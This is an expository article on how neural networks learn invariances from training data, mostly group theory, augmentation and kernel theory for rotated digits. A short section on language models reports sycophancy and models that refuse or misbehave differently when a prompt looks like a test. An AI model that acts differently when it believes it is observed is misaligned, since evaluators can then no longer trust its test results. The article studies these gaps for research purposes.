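# When Training Data Teaches a Model the Invariances Its Developers Intend

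## What an invariance is and where a trained model can get one

A model is invariant to a change in its input if that change leaves its output the same. For example, a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs should give a photograph and its mirror image the same label, because reflection does not change which animal is shown. Developers also want invariances in conduct, such as a chatbot declining a dangerous request however the user words it. Engineers can sometimes guarantee an invariance through the model's structure, but more often the model has to learn it from training data. Researchers are still studying how reliably models do this, especially for inputs unlike those in the training set.

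### One picture and four turns

A classifier f reads a small image x of a handwritten digit and returns a probability for each possible digit. Repeating an anticlockwise quarter-turn, written r, gives four transformations: no turn, the quarter-turn r, the half-turn r² and the three-quarter turn r³. A fourth quarter-turn returns the image to its original orientation. These transformations form a *group*: applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying one of the four, one of them changes nothing, and each has an inverse among the four that undoes it. (The formal definition also requires that the bracketing of successive transformations makes no difference, which is automatic here.) The *orbit* of x is the set of images the group produces from it. If x shows a handwritten 4, its orbit is that same 4 in four orientations.

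The classifier is invariant under the group if

f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every image x.

For quarter-turns it is enough to check r, since f(r²x) = f(r(rx)) = f(rx) = f(x), and the same step covers r³. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, use this shortcut to reduce the invariance of a linear model to a single matrix equation, W(I − R) = 0, where W is the matrix the model applies to its input, R is the matrix of the turn and I is the identity. The shortcut works only if f(rx) = f(x) for every image x, including already turned images. If a network is only known to give the same output for upright digits and their quarter-turns, it could still give any output for an upside-down digit.

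Some outputs ought to change along with the input. Suppose another network returns an arrow pointing to the top of the digit. When the picture turns, the arrow should turn too, and this property is *equivariance*:

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x),

where ρ(g) is the matrix that carries out the transformation g on outputs. For the quarter-turn, ρ(r) sends an arrow (a, b) to (−b, a), so an arrow pointing up, (0, 1), comes to point left, (−1, 0). Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves every output alone. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the standard scientific example: the energy of a molecule does not depend on which way round it sits, while the forces on its atoms turn with it.

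Real networks seldom satisfy these equations exactly, so researchers measure an *invariance error*. A common measure compares the probabilities for x with those for gx using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions coincide, and then aggregates over images and transformations. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure, among others. If a network gives an upright 4 a 90% chance of being a 4 and the turned copy 60%, with the remainder going to the same other digit both times, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, so the network is not invariant even though it labels both pictures correctly. The paper also uses a stricter measure on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. This measure is stricter because adding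 the same constant to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities.

Invariance error has to be interpreted alongside accuracy, because a function that returns the same answer for every input has an invariance error of zero. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) found that networks with random, untrained weights gave more rotation-invariant predictions than trained networks with rotation invariance built in, probably because an untrained network barely responds to its input.

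### Four sources

The easiest source of an invariance is variation already in the training data. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The model had learned ten rotated copies of a single curve detector without being instructed to. It had also learned mirror-image detectors for dog heads facing left and right, which later units combined into a detector that responds to a dog head facing either way. Some families of rotated detectors were missing copies. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) concluded that the training images are the main source of invariance in ImageNet models. Two quite different architectures ended up with similar invariance to shifts and changes of scale.

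In *data augmentation*, the developer creates the variation by adding rotated copies of each training digit and keeping the label (or, for an equivariant task, transforming the label to match). This works with any architecture and usually helps, but the resulting invariance or equivariance is only approximate. *SEIS* (2026) found that augmentation with shifts, rotations and similar distortions raised an invariance score in the deepest layer of an image classifier from about 0.28 to 0.41, still well short of complete invariance.

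Alternatively, the developer can penalise the error directly by adding ν times the invariance error to the task loss, the quantity that training ordinarily minimises. The number ν sets the trade-off between invariance and task performance. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) applies this method to equivariance, using unconstrained models, whose architecture does not enforce the symmetry. These models matched or beat constrained ones and ran up to ten times faster.

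The remaining source is architecture, which makes the invariance hold whatever values the weights take. There are several ways of doing it:

- Weight sharing. An ordinary convolutional network applies one small filter at every position in the image, so a shifted picture produces shifted responses. A group-convolutional network also applies the filter in all four orientations. Averaging the responses over orientations at the end then removes the dependence on the turn.
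- Averaging over the group. The developer runs any classifier on all four versions and uses ¼[f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)]. Turning x only shuffles the four terms, so the average cannot move. The price is four runs in place of one, and for continuous rotations a finite sample has to stand in for the full average.
- A standard pose. A rule or a small network estimates which way up the input is, turns it to a fixed orientation and passes it on. This is cheap, but on a nearly symmetric object a tiny change can flip the estimate.

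Lippmann and Hamprecht note that built-in symmetry also adds computing time and can make training harder. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, left rotational symmetry out of the architecture and relied on augmentation. In simplified models, the data-driven and built-in approaches can produce the same result. Duan and Montúfar prove this for deep linear networks, given full augmentation or a very strong penalty, and theorists have made similar comparisons for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to the training examples.

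### Correct, unchanged, and unchanged on new data

A report that a network "learned" an invariance can mean that the network classifies transformed inputs correctly, that its output stays the same across the range of inputs and transformations used in training, or that its output also stays the same outside that range. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee that the network meets the next.

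Moskalev and colleagues found that a network can classify rotated digits accurately even though its logits change with rotation. They trained small networks on handwritten digits in all four orientations, leaving out the 9 because a rotated 6 looks like one. A network trained with augmentation alone classified 94.0% of test digits correctly, against 94.6% for a network with the symmetry built in. But its logit error, which measures how much the logits change when a digit is rotated, was 98.6, against zero for the other network. The augmented network also relied on different parts of the digit in different orientations. When the important regions were realigned, their similarity was 0.17 out of a possible 1. The network had in effect learned four separate ways of recognising a 4, and the task did not require it to merge them. Its output probabilities changed much less than its logits, so whether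 it counts as invariant within the training range depends on the measure.

To get outside that range, Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing. The augmented network's invariance deteriorated quickly, even after slight blending. Invariance held up in the built-in network and in a network trained with an added penalty on the logit error, but the penalised network's accuracy was only 87.9%. They attribute the lost accuracy to the penalty on sensitivity to turns, which made the network less sensitive to every kind of change, including the differences between digits.

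Kvinge and colleagues found a milder result. They trained convolutional networks on rotated digits and tested them on unfamiliar image collections. The internal features of these networks were somewhat less invariant than those of networks with rotational symmetry built in, but the difference was small compared with how much both differed from untrained networks. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they used different architectures and one measured outputs while the other measured internal features. Kvinge and colleagues still advise that built-in symmetry may be safer where invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

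### Coverage

The invariance we can expect a model to learn depends on *coverage*, meaning which transformations appear in the training data and for which inputs. We can distinguish four levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Example with digits | What the model must generalise to |
|---|---|---|
| Every transformation for every class | 0 to 8, each in all four orientations | New handwriting, in orientations already shown for that digit |
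| Every transformation for some classes only | 0 to 4 in all orientations, 5 to 8 upright | Turned versions of digits shown only upright |
| A limited range of transformations | All digits, tilted by at most 30 degrees | Larger turns |
| None | All digits upright | Any turn at all |

The digit networks above had the fullest coverage in the table and were still not exactly invariant. They showed no invariance on the blended clothing pictures, even though they had been trained on those rotations. Collections of real photographs mix the levels of coverage. ImageNet, for example, has curves at every angle but very few upside-down dogs.

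### From pictures to assistants

Much the same vocabulary applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. *Behavioural invariance* means that an assistant acts the same way across differences its developers regard as irrelevant. For example, it should give the same medical facts in Portuguese as in English, and the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. It should not judge an essay more favourably because the user claims to love it. It should refuse a harmful request whether the request arrives in chat or as a step in a task that uses software tools. It should also behave the same way in tests and in real use. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith (2026) ask for consistency "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

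Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, write these demands in the same form, f(g(x)) = f(x), where g now rewrites the prompt. For sycophancy, the habit of bending answers towards the user's views, they pair two prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different preferences, and require the two answers to mean the same. Safety testing relies on such invariances because testers can try only a small number of prompts. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if irrelevant framing sways a model's decisions, results on a fixed set of test prompts are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that even minimal, uninformative context changed the behaviour of every model tested.

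The gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs reappears here. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a safety test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate automated audits.

Two things make assistants harder than rotated digits. The changes form no neat group. Translating a prompt into Portuguese and back rarely returns the original wording, so there is no exact inverse, and nobody can list every paraphrase of a question. Without a known group there is nothing for weight sharing to build on and no complete orbit to average over, and an invariance error covers only the variants that a tester thought to write. (Images have this problem as well; Kvinge and colleagues' measures cannot handle a change of background, for which no symmetry group is known.)

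The other difficulty is that some of these changes should sometimes alter the answer. A user's opinion is no reason to misstate a fact, but a user who says "I think it's the fuse, the lights went out as well" has supplied evidence. Developers also want models to adapt to some context. For example, OpenAI's statement of intended behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), includes defaults that users or developers may override. The aim is then *selectivity*, which means ignoring a feature when it is misleading but still using it when it is informative. Rotating digits raised a small version of this problem, since half a turn makes a 6 into a 9, but dropping one digit solved it.

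### The stages of training

A language model is trained in stages, and the coverage of the data can differ sharply between them. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge and varied corpus. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines *midtraining* as any intermediate phase that mixes general data with more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. Post-training follows, on a dataset that is usually narrower than the pretraining corpus and often orders of magnitude smaller. It relies mainly on two methods. In supervised *fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In *reinforcement learning*, it generates its own responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Refusal training* uses either method to teach the model to decline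 harmful requests.

Pres and colleagues point out that standard versions of both methods score each response separately, so nothing in the objective compares the answers to two versions of one prompt. Invariance can still emerge, but only if the data has sufficient coverage. They doubt that more data of the usual kind will be enough, because sycophancy and inconsistency persist in models trained on much of the available internet text. They propose adding a term that rewards agreement between related answers, which is the idea behind consistency training.

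Pretraining shows a model many languages and formats, but the behaviour that developers want to hold constant, such as refusing, comes largely from later, narrower data. If those data are mostly English conversations, the model will have seen plenty of tool calls but few or none paired with a refusal, much as it might see a digit only upright. Post-training can even introduce a dependence that developers did not intend. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave models the same tasks framed as a test or as live use. The post-trained version of OLMo-3, an openly released model, refused more often when the prompt looked like a test, while the version from before post-training showed the opposite pattern. This is pilot evidence, and none of the other model families in the study became more prone to refuse under test framing.

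## Theory of a fully shown symmetry: augmentation against built-in structure

The best case for learning an invariance is when developers know the symmetry group and can show the model every transformation of every training example. Theorists have worked out how much data a symmetry saves in this case, whether augmentation saves as much as built-in structure, and whether the trained model stays invariant on inputs unlike its training data. Their answers are exact for kernel regression, a simple method that very wide neural networks approximate, and weaker for networks of ordinary size.

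### Averaging over an orbit

Suppose a classifier gives an upright handwritten 4 a probability of 0.9 of being a 4, and gives the same picture 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 after one, two and three quarter-turns. One way to build in invariance to these rotations is to average the four outputs. This *orbit average*, f̄(x), is 0.75 for all four pictures. Averaging removes the variance among the four outputs, which is (0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²)/4 = 0.0125.

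Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, turn this into a general result. They assume that the data distribution is itself invariant, so that a turned picture is as likely to occur as the original. Then f̄ has the same mean as f, and the variance of f splits into two parts:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)].

The term Var f̄(X) measures how much outputs vary between orbits, and the other term measures how much they vary within an orbit. Suppose the data contain only one other digit, to which the classifier gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 in its four orientations, with an average of 0.35. The variance over all eight pictures is 0.0525. Averaging removes the 0.0125 that lies within the orbits and leaves the 0.04 that lies between the two digits. Since averaging keeps the mean the same and cannot increase the variance, it never increases the expected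 squared error of an estimate, provided the assumption about the data holds.

Augmentation averages the loss instead of the output. Developers apply a random transformation each time a training example comes up, and Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising the loss averaged over the example's whole orbit. The correct output for the 4 is 1, so the four squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.075. The squared error of the averaged output is 0.25², or 0.0625. The difference, 0.0125, is the variance of the outputs within the orbit. Augmentation with squared error therefore includes a penalty on invariance error, much like the one developers can add by hand, but it applies only at the training examples.

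### Kernel regression and very wide networks

Whether a penalty at the training examples has any effect elsewhere depends on the model. In kernel regression it does. A *kernel* K(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Given training inputs x₁ to xₙ, the method predicts

f̂(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + … + aₙK(xₙ, x),

a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Kernel *ridge* regression chooses the weights that minimise the mean squared error plus a penalty on complicated functions. The solution has a closed form, which Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, write as a = (K + nηI)⁻¹y. Here K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, y is the list of labels and η is the strength of the penalty. Nothing in the answer depends on a random starting point.

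The *neural tangent kernel* links neural networks to kernel methods. A training step on one example x′ changes the network's weights, and so its output at every other input x. The change at x is proportional to the inner product of two gradients of the output with respect to the weights, one taken at x and the other at x′. That inner product is the kernel. In a network of ordinary size it changes as the weights change, but *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide network of ReLU units (which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero), trained to completion, gives essentially the same predictions as kernel regression.

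Treating the kernel as fixed makes wide networks much easier to analyse because, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains, it replaces a highly non-convex problem with a convex one. But a fixed kernel cannot represent a network learning new features, such as the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

### How much data a symmetry saves

We build an invariance into a kernel K by averaging K over the group of transformations. The invariant kernel K_G(x, x′) is the mean of K(gx, x′) over all transformations g in the group. All versions of a picture then have the same similarity to any training example, so every prediction is invariant. Three teams of theorists have calculated, under different assumptions, how many fewer examples K_G needs than K.

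In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) hold the number of input dimensions fixed and let the number of examples grow. They assume inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, a group that permutes the coordinates (as a quarter-turn of a square picture permutes its pixels), bounded noise, and an invariant target function of a given smoothness. In their bound, an invariant kernel with n examples performs as if it had n/ν, where ν is at most 1 and falls towards 1/|G| as data accumulate, and |G| is the number of transformations in the group. For quarter-turns |G| is 4, so each example can be worth up to four.

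The full saving requires many samples because the kernels build their predictions from polynomials and need more data to learn those of higher degree. At high degree, only about one in |G| polynomials is invariant, so K_G has far fewer coefficients to estimate. With little data, both kernels can learn only low-degree polynomials, a much larger proportion of which can be invariant, so K_G may save less.

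Even the full saving can be small. If we know only that the target has a limited rate of change, the bound falls as n^(−2/(d+1)) in d dimensions. Taken literally for 28 by 28 pixel images, where d is 784, a fourfold gain in effective examples lowers the bound by less than half a per cent. Symmetry doesn't remove the difficulty of learning in high dimensions, so methods that succeed on images must also exploit other structure.

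*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere or on the corners of a hypercube, as the dimension d grows and the number of examples grows as a power of d. It classifies symmetry groups by a number α, here at most 1, where invariance reduces the number of independent polynomials at each degree by a factor of about d^α. Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d^ℓ examples with an ordinary kernel and about d^(ℓ−α) with an invariant one. For cyclic shifts of a d-pixel signal, α is 1. With 30 pixels and a cubic target, invariance therefore reduces the requirement from on the order of 27,000 examples to on the order of 900, and simulations at that size followed the predicted scaling.

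The factor d^α can differ from the size of the group. Continuous shifts of a signal with d frequency components form an infinite group, but the saving is only a factor of d. For the four quarter-turns, α is zero because four transformations can cut the count by at most a factor of four, however large the picture is.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka cover continuous groups as well, acting on any compact smooth space M. They assume a target with well-behaved derivatives up to order s, and find an error proportional to

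(σ² vol(M/G)/n)^(s/(s+d/2)),

where σ² is the noise variance and M/G is the space of orbits, with volume vol(M/G) and dimension d. For a finite group the volume shrinks by a factor of |G|, which again makes each example worth |G| examples. A continuous group can also lower the dimension, and this changes the rate at which error falls. For example, a function on a globe that ignores rotation about the axis depends only on latitude, so d is 1 instead of 2. With s = 2 the error then falls as n^(−0.8) instead of n^(−0.67). They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

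### Augmenting the data or averaging the outputs

Developers who cannot design an invariant kernel can get the same result by augmenting the data. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) linked augmentation to the pooling step that makes some convolutional networks invariant. Mei and colleagues state the general result that, for any finite group, ridge regression with an ordinary kernel on the fully augmented data produces exactly the same function as ridge regression with the invariant kernel on the original data.

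Kernel regression on a fully augmented dataset can be invariant at every input, even though augmentation imposes invariance only at the training points. Suppose the kernel depends only on the inner product of its inputs, so that turning both pictures together leaves their similarity unchanged. All four copies of a training digit carry the same label, so turning the whole augmented dataset only reshuffles it. Because the regression problem has a unique solution, reshuffling cannot change it, and the four copies must get equal weights. Each digit then contributes a multiple of K(xᵢ, x) + K(rxᵢ, x) + K(r²xᵢ, x) + K(r³xᵢ, x), which is four times the invariant kernel. The prediction is a sum of these invariant functions, so it is invariant even for pictures of things that never appeared in training. The drawback is a larger table of similarities, which for 1,000 digits grows from one million entries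 to 16 million.

*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) extends the comparison to infinitely wide networks. Averaging the kernel of a fully connected network over the group gives the kernel of a matching group-convolutional network. So the average prediction of many fully connected networks trained with full augmentation equals that of the group-convolutional networks throughout training.

Mei and colleagues show that training an ordinary kernel model without augmentation and averaging its outputs over the group afterwards gains little in their high-dimensional setting. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, an ordinary kernel learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ and almost nothing beyond it. Averaging can remove errors that vary within an orbit, but these are already small, and it cannot recover the missing higher-degree part. For groups with α = 1, the invariant kernel learns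 one degree more from the same data.

Averaging afterwards still brings some gain. Elesedy (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*, splits any predictor into an invariant part and a remainder whose orbit average is zero. When the target is invariant, averaging reduces the squared test error by exactly the mean square of the remainder. For kernel ridge regression on noisy data, Elesedy proves that this reduction is strictly positive on average, with a lower bound that shrinks roughly as 1/n when the ridge penalty is fixed. The two results are consistent because a positive gain can be negligible compared with the remaining error.

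For some simpler estimators, adding transformed copies to the data has the same effect as averaging the outputs. *Data Augmentation* (Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka, 2026) studies one such class, projection estimators, which compute each coefficient as a plain average over the data, so each copy contributes separately. In ridge regression, however, the weights depend on one another through the matrix inverse, so adding copies changes the fit itself.

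In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) conclude that feature averaging (averaging a network's outputs or internal features over the group) is better than augmentation. This seems to be the opposite ranking, but they compare the loss of a single function before and after averaging. For a convex loss such as squared error, the loss of an average never exceeds the average loss, which is why the averaged output for the 4 had a loss of 0.0625 and the separate outputs averaged 0.075. Mei and colleagues compare two training procedures that produce different functions. A kernel model trained on fully augmented data is already invariant, so averaging does not change it and neither method is better.

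A neural network trained with augmentation usually still gives different outputs for inputs in the same orbit, so Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging those outputs at test time. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) concludes that the gap between augmentation and architectures with built-in symmetry depends on unequal computation at test time, so comparisons of the two should take that computation into account.

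Lyle and colleagues also argue from PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected error using its training error and a measure of how far training has moved it from a prior guess. Averaging merges many functions into one, so it can only reduce that distance. In a test on 3D scans of household objects, where the order of the points is irrelevant, a fully connected network had a bound of 1.75, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A network with order-invariance built in had a bound of 0.533 and a test error of 24.5%, compared with 65% for the fully connected one. They acknowledge that a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error. On pictures of clothing, averaging during training lowered the training loss but led to overfitting.

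### Networks of ordinary size

Augmentation does make a single trained model exactly invariant when the model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn with no nonlinear step between them. Duan and Montúfar analyse such networks with a narrow middle layer, squared error, a finite cyclic group and training inputs that span the input space. They compare the critical points, where the gradient is zero and training might stall. Full augmentation and built-in invariance have the same critical points, namely the global optimum and some saddle points, where some direction still reduces the loss. An explicit penalty on invariance error adds more critical points, but these are also saddles. As the penalty grows, the optimum of the penalised loss moves continuously to the built-in solution.

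This result depends largely on linearity. If a linear map gives the same output for x and rx for every x in a set that spans the input space, it does so for every input. A nonlinear network has no such guarantee, which is why the digit networks of Moskalev and colleagues could lose their invariance on clothing. Lyle and colleagues saw the same failure grow during training. As a network learned from digits in all four orientations, its predictions varied less across rotated digits but more across rotated pictures of clothing.

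Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that the average prediction of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is equivariant for all inputs and at all training times if the networks are trained separately from random starting weights with full augmentation. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to finite-width networks, random augmentation and ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

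1. Turning the input has the same effect on the output as applying the opposite turn to the weights, for example by turning the network's filters.
2. If the starting weights come from a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, every network has turned twins that are equally likely to occur.
3. Augmentation makes the training process treat the twins alike, so they remain equally likely after any number of steps.

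Suppose one network gives our 4 the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 in its four orientations. Its three twins give the same values shifted by one, two and three places, so the first twin gives 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. Each network's output changes when the picture turns, but the average of the four is 0.75 in every orientation. The guarantee applies to the ensemble's average, so a developer who deploys just one of the networks gets no benefit from it.

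The theorem also holds before any training, so the ensemble's invariance on unfamiliar inputs comes from the symmetric starting weights, and augmentation only keeps training from destroying it. The average prediction on those inputs can be invariant and still be wrong.

The theorem assumes an architecture that does not favour any orientation, and the same paper tested this condition with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated digits. With symmetrically shaped filters, the ensembles gave an average of 3.97 of the four versions of each test digit the same label as the upright one. The average was 3.89 on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, which are unlike the training data. With asymmetrically shaped filters, the averages fell to 3.91 for digits and 3.66 for photographs. The remaining error for the symmetric filters probably comes from averaging 1,000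 networks instead of infinitely many.

Few developers have the resources for a thousand training runs. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) instead trains one probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions of networks sampled from it. If the prior and the starting distribution are symmetric, then under mild conditions augmented training keeps the exact average equivariant. With T samples, the paper's bound on the sampling error shrinks as 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

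In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that if a single network is exactly equivariant from input to output, each of its layers must be equivariant too, leaving aside inactive neurons. They assume *identifiability*, meaning that the function a network computes determines its weights, up to changes that don't affect the function, such as swapping two neurons in a layer. If rotating the input leaves the output unchanged, then rotating the first layer's weights instead must give a network that computes the same function. By identifiability, the original and rotated weights differ only by a change such as a reordering of neurons, and that reordering is how the rotation acts on the hidden layer.

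This may help explain why trained networks contain families of rotated detectors. But the theorem assumes exact equivariance on all inputs and does not show that training reaches it. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with tanh or sigmoid units, but it remains an open problem for the widely used ReLU.

### What practice lacks

Full augmentation is impossible for continuous groups and impractical for large ones. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka show that a random sample of transformations can be enough for accuracy. In their setting, the sample must be about as large as the dimension of the model's function space divided by the dimension of its invariant part. For linear functions of 20 numbers whose order is irrelevant, that ratio is 20, whereas the group contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. But exact invariance requires the whole group if the model is sufficiently expressive.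 For example, averaging the outputs for our 4 over only the first three orientations gives 0.8, but starting from the picture after one quarter-turn gives 0.7.

The theorems also assume that transformed inputs are as common as the originals in the data the model will be used on. Rotating photographs of dogs violates this assumption, because most such photographs are upright. When the assumption holds only approximately, Chen and colleagues find that averaging still lowers variance but introduces bias, so augmentation can make a model worse. Developers must also know the group of transformations in advance, which rules out changes such as paraphrase.

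Full coverage is the hardest condition to meet. The kernel proof requires complete orbits so that all copies get equal weight, and the ensemble proof requires every transformation to be present so that the twins stay equally likely. If a developer rotates the digits 0 to 4 but leaves 5 to 8 upright, neither proof applies, and whether the model recognises a rotated 7 depends on what its kernel or architecture carries over from the other digits.

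## Theory of a partly shown symmetry: why the gap is often not filled

If every 7 in the training data is upright, the data do not determine how a classifier will label a 7 lying on its side, even if other digits appear in every orientation. Changing a classifier's outputs only on rotated 7s does not affect how well it fits the data, though it may change whether the classifier is invariant. How the classifier labels rotated 7s therefore depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others when all of them fit the data.

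### Many functions fit the same data

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study this problem for functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. If the input xᵢ is +1 in every training example, then f(x) and

f(x) + (1 − xᵢ)Δ(x)

agree on the whole training set for any function Δ, because 1 − xᵢ is always zero there. Once xᵢ is −1 they can differ by any amount.

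One of their examples is a majority vote among three voters, where voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The majority function is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), but ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) gives the same result in all six training cases. The second function is simpler in that it never multiplies more than two votes together. Abbe and colleagues prove that several simplified models learn the fit with the least weight on high-order products, and they found the same tendency in experiments with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In this example, that fit is the second function, which returns +1 for the votes (−1, −1, +1), although two of the three voters chose −1.

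A majority does not depend on who cast which vote. The training data included (+1, −1, −1) and (−1, +1, −1), both with the result −1, so a learner restricted to functions that ignore the order of the voters would have had to give (−1, −1, +1) the same result. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) states the general rule that if a function respects a symmetry, its value at one input determines its values across that input's orbit, and that otherwise group structure alone gives no basis for extending the function beyond the inputs shown.

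### One missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested how standard image classifiers handle such a gap. They rotated every picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to eight angles 45 degrees apart. The training set contained all eight poses for nine of the digits and every pose except upright for the tenth. This coverage is generous, because the training set still included the tenth digit tilted 45 degrees to either side of upright. They repeated the test with each digit as the incomplete one.

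They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three did about as well on new handwriting in familiar poses as on the training images, but far worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, so *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later, did not occur within that time. Using more angles helped, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

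One complication is that the experiment kept both 6 and 9, so for those two digits the networks faced some real ambiguity.

### The spectral error

To explain the failure, Perin and Deny replace the network with kernel regression, which very wide networks approximate. They also reduce the data to one picture from each of two classes, A and B, with each picture shown in N poses. They label the poses of A +1 and those of B −1, and arrange all 2N pictures in a circle so that A and B alternate. If the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many steps apart they are, the table of similarities, K, is *circulant*, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place.

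Now leave out one picture, train on the others and predict the missing label. Perin and Deny find the error by treating kernel regression as a problem in probability, but a standard identity gets there faster:

1. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, give the error on a left-out example without any retraining. It is the residual of the model trained on everything, divided by 1 − Aᵢᵢ, where A = K(K + cI)⁻¹ and c is the strength of the ridge penalty. As c goes to zero, the residual and the divisor both shrink in proportion to c, and their ratio tends to [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of labels.
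2. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves around the circle. The labels +1, −1, +1, … form the fastest wave that 2N points can carry, so Ky = λ_N y, where λ_N is the eigenvalue for that highest frequency. It follows that K⁻¹y = y/λ_N.
3. K⁻¹ is also circulant, so its diagonal entries are all equal. Each one therefore equals the average of the inverse eigenvalues of K, written ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

Dividing gives what Perin and Deny call the *spectral error*:

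ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The prediction for the missing picture is its correct label multiplied by 1 − ε. The classifier is right if ε is below 1 and wrong if it is above 1.

The smallest useful case has four points, with two poses each of digits A and B. The first row of K is (1, a, b, a), where a is the similarity between pictures of A and B, and b is the similarity between two poses of the same digit.

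| Quantity | a = 0.6, b = 0.3 | a = 0.1, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₀ = 1 + 2a + b | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| λ₁ = λ₃ = 1 − b | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| λ₂ = 1 − 2a + b (highest frequency) | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average of the inverses, ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ | 3.31 | 1.11 |
| Spectral error ε | 3.02 | 0.82 |
| Prediction when the correct label is +1 | −2.02 | +0.18 |

With a = 0.6, each picture resembles the other digit more than it resembles its own turned copy, and the model misclassifies the missing picture. With a = 0.1, the prediction is narrowly correct. If b stays at 0.3, the prediction changes sign when a is about 0.21. The missing picture has two neighbours from the wrong class and only one from its own, so a slightly greater resemblance to its own class is not enough for a correct prediction.

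### Success by interpolation

The formula gives two conditions for a small error. The first is a large λ_N, which requires well-separated classes. In the table, lowering a from 0.6 to 0.1 raised the highest-frequency eigenvalue from 0.1 to 1.1. The second is a large ⟨λ⁻¹⟩, which requires densely sampled orbits. When adjacent poses are almost identical, K has many eigenvalues close to zero, and their inverses are very large.

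Perin and Deny illustrate both conditions with points on two parallel circles, one for each class. They use a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity decreases with squared distance. The table below applies their formula to circles of radius 1 and the kernel exp(−½ × distance²). The missing point's correct label is +1.

| Poses per class | Prediction, circles 1.18 apart | Prediction, circles coincide |
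|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.87 |
| 4 | +0.31 | −4.02 |
| 8 | +0.96 | −11.6 |

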